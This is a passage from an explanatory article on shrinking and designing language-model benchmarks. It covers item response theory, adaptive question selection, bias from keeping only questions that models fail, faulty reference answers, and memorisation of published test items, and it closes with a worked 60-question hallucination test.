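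The information a question gives about a model's ability is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when difficulty equals ability. For a model of ability 1, the sharper version of the question about the linguist gives 1 unit and the blunter version gives 0.0625, so one sharp question gives as much information as 16 blunt ones. An easy question with a difficulty of −3 and a discrimination of 2 gives the same model only 0.0013 units, so it would take about 750 such questions to match the sharper linguist question.

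The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. So in principle, 25 sharp, well-matched questions give the same precision as 400 blunt ones.

### Small subsets of large tests

In *tinyBenchmarks*, Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) applied this theory to MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. They had results for 395 models and used those from three quarters of the models to choose the questions. They grouped questions with similar difficulty and demands into 100 clusters, picked one question from each, and weighted it by the size of its cluster. They also used the theory to predict a new model's answers to the questions it had not been asked.

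For the remaining models, the estimated accuracy was off by about 2 percentage points on average and almost never by more than 4. For a model that gets half of the questions right, a tester would need about 400 random questions to get an equally close estimate.

*metabench* (Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues, 2024) reduced six tests from a total of 28,632 questions to 858. It used answers from more than 5,000 models and first discarded questions that over 95% of them got right. The shortened tests estimated full-test scores with a root-mean-square error of 1.24 points for a single test and 0.58 points for the average of all six. But the best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size had an error of 0.80 points on that average. Much of the reduction was therefore possible without item response theory, because many of the original questions overlapped.

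An adaptive test goes further and picks each question according to the model's earlier answers, as some computerised exams do. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, always ask the question that gives the most information at the current estimate of ability. They tried this on partly trained versions of six models and checked how well the results predicted each version's rank on a second test of the same skill. These are the average errors, in ranks:

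| Questions | Random, scored by accuracy | Random, scored by ability | Adaptive, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions did nearly as well as 500 randomly chosen ones scored in the usual way. More than half of the improvement at ten questions came from scoring that gives more weight to questions with high discrimination.

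Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the method to six tests of whether models respond safely to harmful requests. Where adaptive selection could reach a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full test, it cut the number of questions by at least 80%. The largest cut was 99.9%, which reduced a test of 5,694 questions to a handful. Giving every model the same fixed subset of questions saved almost as many.

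### Stronger models and close pairs

These methods choose questions with the help of earlier models' answers, so they can fail when a new model behaves differently. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 tests. In one comparison, the new models were a random selection from the same pool as the earlier ones. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half of the pool and the new ones the strongest 30%. These are the average errors in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, with 50 questions:

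| Method | Similar new models | Stronger new models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with regression | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Random sample, corrected with predictions | 3.3 | 4.0 |

The method that did best on similar models was off by almost 13 points on stronger ones. Only the last method still beat a plain average over random questions, because it uses earlier models' answers just to adjust that average.

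Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a random sample twice as large beats every method, even for similar models. Their averages don't support this at 50 questions. The best method gave an error of 2.7 points with 50 questions, compared with 3.3 points for 100 random questions. The conclusion holds for stronger models, where 100 random questions gave an error of 3.1 points.

Polo and colleagues found that their method still worked when the new models were the most recent quarter of their collection. The two results are compatible because the newest models on a public leaderboard are not always the strongest. A tester comparing the leading models of 2026 is closer to the harsher case. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no earlier model answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, although a stronger model might answer some of them easily.

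A subset of questions can also misorder models with similar scores, even when its rank correlation is high. Spagliardi and colleagues calculated their correlation of 0.90 on ten models at a time. If a subset swapped first and second place, third and fourth, and so on down the list, the correlation would still be 0.94. Errors in estimated scores can also reverse close pairs. If two estimates are each off by about 2 points, and the errors are unrelated, the gap between them is off by nearly 3.

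In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening tests and found no reduction that is safe for every test. They warn that separating models with close scores may take almost all the questions, and advise testers to leave a comparison unresolved if the shortened test can't separate the models. Adaptive tests also give each model different questions, so the tester loses much of the benefit of comparing answers to the same ones.

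Most of these subsets also predict accuracy, which is a poor guide to hallucination. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 1,000 corrected SimpleQA questions. Claude Opus 4 got 19% right and o4-mini 23%. But Claude Opus 4 got only 16% wrong, compared with 73.5% for o4-mini, because Claude left most questions unanswered. A subset that reproduced both accuracies perfectly would not show this difference in wrong answers.

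A tester could instead fit the formula to a different outcome, such as whether a reply contains a false answer. A program that always declines would then have the highest possible ability. Fitting two scales would be better, one for whether a model answers and one for whether its answers are right.

### Fame as a measure of difficulty

A person's fame gives a rough idea of how hard questions about them will be, before any model has answered. PopQA (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) measured fame by Wikipedia page views. Models of the time did much better on its popular subjects than on its obscure ones. Head-to-Tail, a 2023 test, sorted its subjects into popularity levels. The 2025 results of Bang and colleagues also fit the pattern of models doing better on popular subjects.

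*KGHaluBench* replaces separate levels with a continuous scale, on the grounds that one level can mix questions of quite different difficulty. It combines seven statistics about each subject, including page views, the length of the Wikipedia page and the number of links to other entries. Its formula is

difficulty = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(Q − P)))

where *Q* is the average complexity of the requested facts, *P* is the subject's popularity and α sets how steep the curve is. *Q* matters because some facts about a subject are much better known than others. An album's artist, for example, is usually easier to recall than its record label.

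Fame is a less precise measure of a question's difficulty than an estimate based on models' answers, as Li's results for similarly cited researchers showed. It also doesn't measure how well a question separates models. But a tester can look it up without running dozens of models, and no particular model's mistakes influence the choice of people.

### Questions that a model has already failed

Many test makers use a model's mistakes to choose questions, as OpenAI did for SimpleQA. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) started from questions that reflect what many users want to know, then kept only those that were still hard for models. This removes questions that every model gets right, so the remaining ones separate strong models better.

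The error rate on questions chosen to separate models doesn't show how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions and two models each get 100 wrong, 60 of which are the same. If the tester keeps only the 100 questions that the first model failed, the first model's error rate becomes 100% and the second's becomes 60%, though both are wrong 10% of the time in ordinary use. A model closely related to the first, which makes mostly the same mistakes, would also look unfairly bad.

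*SimpleQA Verified* shows signs of this effect. When Haas and colleagues had to choose between questions, they preferred those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. They scored models by F1, here a combination of the share correct among all questions and the share correct among attempted ones. Only four of the 13 models had a significantly different score on the new set:

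| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3 | 28.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.5 | 23.4 |

GPT-4o, one of the models used for the selection, lost 3.5 points, and two successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4 or more. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 2.6 points ahead of o4-mini to 4.7 points behind. But the newer Gemini models' scores barely changed, so resemblance to the selecting models can't fully explain the drops. Haas and colleagues also changed the mix of topics and types of answer.

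Testers can avoid the worst of this by selecting questions with models that are not in the comparison. They can also estimate the error rate in ordinary use if they know how common each kind of question is. Suppose 90% of users' questions are easy and 10% are hard, and the tester asks 30 of each. If a model answers all the easy ones correctly but gets 12 of the hard ones wrong, its estimated error rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 40%, or 4%. The estimate is imprecise, because 30 correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5% on easy questions.

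### Faulty reference answers

OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions to estimate how many were defective, and that person disagreed with the reference answer on 5.6%. OpenAI's researchers read these cases and blamed half on the third person or the grader and half on the questions, which were ambiguous or had sources that contradicted each other. This gives an estimate of about 3% defective questions, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%.

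Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left when they compared sources. They removed 101 that were ambiguous or had more than one defensible answer, and another 44 because sources disagreed about a number. Together these make up 12% of the 1,218 questions, four times OpenAI's estimate.

They may simply have applied a stricter standard, but choosing questions that models fail also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose 3% of reference answers are wrong. Models that answer those questions correctly will be marked wrong on all of them. If the models also fail 30% of the other questions, the share of failed questions with wrong reference answers is 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.30), or about 9%.

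Some reference answers were correct but too exact. On a SimpleQA question about how many people visited Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the original grader rejected an answer only 46 visitors away from the reference figure of 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues therefore added an acceptable range to such answers. Removing disputed questions and adding ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Selecting the hardest questions in a final step then lowered it to 55.6.

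Faulty reference answers matter most for models that make few errors. Suppose two models have true error rates of 1% and 2%, but 3% of the questions have faulty reference answers that cause the grader to mark both models wrong. Their measured error rates are then about 4% and 5%. The gap is almost unchanged, but its random variation is much larger. If each model answers its own set of questions, detecting the gap takes about 7,100 questions per model, compared with 2,300 if no reference answers were faulty.

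If both models answer the same questions, a faulty question does not harm the comparison as long as they give the same answer. It can still favour a cautious model, which avoids being wrongly marked incorrect by abstaining. Faulty questions also make perfect scores less likely. If 3% of reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every correct answer would get 20 out of 20 only 54% of the time.

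Item response theory can help find mislabelled questions, because strong models fail them about as often as weak ones, so their discrimination is low. Using MMLU questions that people had reviewed for errors, Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions in a random set of 100 and 0.01 in an adaptive one.

### Published questions

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in training data, and a small test is easier to memorise than a large one. Kipnis and colleagues measured the effect by training three small Llama models on one version of their test. They then retested each model on the same questions, on the same questions with the answer options shuffled, and on a second version with entirely different questions. The gains were, in percentage points:

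| Model | Same questions | Options shuffled | Different questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.6 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.1 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

The models had evidently memorised much of the test, including the positions of the right answers. A gain of 6 to 8 points is larger than many gaps between neighbouring models in a ranking. Open-ended questions, such as those asking for a birthday, have no options to shuffle, so a tester needs new questions instead.

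Publication doesn't always distort scores this much. Models score almost the same on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience, but that test has thousands of questions, and a developer could teach a model 60 birthdays without noticing. Questions about invented people are especially vulnerable because future models can learn from a published list that those people don't exist, but the names are easy to replace.

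### A test with 60 questions

A tester with room for only 60 questions could learn the most by varying both the people and the instructions:

1. Choose 20 famous people and 20 obscure ones, and invent another 20. The obscure people should range from minor academics to local councillors, so that some names are half-familiar to the models. Each invented person needs a checkable detail.
2. Write one question per person, with the same wording and the same mix of facts in each group, and without consulting any of the models in the comparison.
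3. Check the 40 real answers against two independent sources. If 3% of them were faulty, there would be a 70% chance of at least one bad question.
4. Ask every question under two instructions. One allows guessing and says that a wrong answer costs nothing. The other gives one point for a right answer, takes away three for a wrong one and gives zero for "I don't know".
5. Collect five replies to each question under each instruction, in separate conversations. This makes 600 replies per model.
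6. Report the shares of right answers, wrong answers and non-answers for each group and instruction, and list refusals separately from abstentions.

The results for one model might look like this (the figures are invented):

| People | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | Guessing allowed | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Famous | Errors penalised | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Obscure | Guessing allowed | 24% | 70% | 6% |
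| Obscure | Errors penalised | 18% | 22% | 60% |
| Invented | Guessing allowed | 0% | 55% | 45% |
| Invented | Errors penalised | 0% | 10% | 90% |

The penalty works well on this model. For every 100 replies about obscure people, it removes 48 wrong answers and only six right ones. But more than half of the remaining answers (22 of 40) are still wrong, so the model should abstain even more often under this penalty. The error rate averaged over the three groups is 43% with guessing allowed and 11% with errors penalised. These averages don't reflect ordinary use, since few users ask about people who don't exist.

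Each row covers 100 replies about only 20 people. If a model's five replies about a person usually agree, the 22% error rate for obscure people has a 95% interval of about 9% to 44%. The interval is narrower if replies about the same person vary.

With one reply per question, this test would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap between two models of about 18 points over all 60 people, or 31 points within a group of 20. This assumes that the models' error rates are near 50% and that their errors overlap as much as they usually do. If half of the variation comes from replies that change between attempts, collecting five replies per question would lower the detectable gaps to about 14 and 24 points.

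That is enough to tell a model that usually invents details about unknown people from one that usually declines. It would probably separate GPT-4o from Mistral 7B, which accepted about twice as many invented things in the tests by Bang and colleagues. The test would also show whether a model responds to a penalty. GPT-5 mini answered nearly every SimpleQA question once told to guess, and a change that large would be obvious even with 20 people.

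The test could not separate overall error rates of 5% and 10%, or of 16% and 19%. It also could not show that a model is reliable about obscure people if the model answers only a few of the questions about them. If a model answered four and got them all right, its error rate on such questions could still be 53%.

Two strong models might both answer every question about the famous people correctly and decline every question about the invented ones. The comparison would then depend on the 20 obscure people, and a 15-point gap between the models would probably go undetected. Any further questions should be about obscure people.
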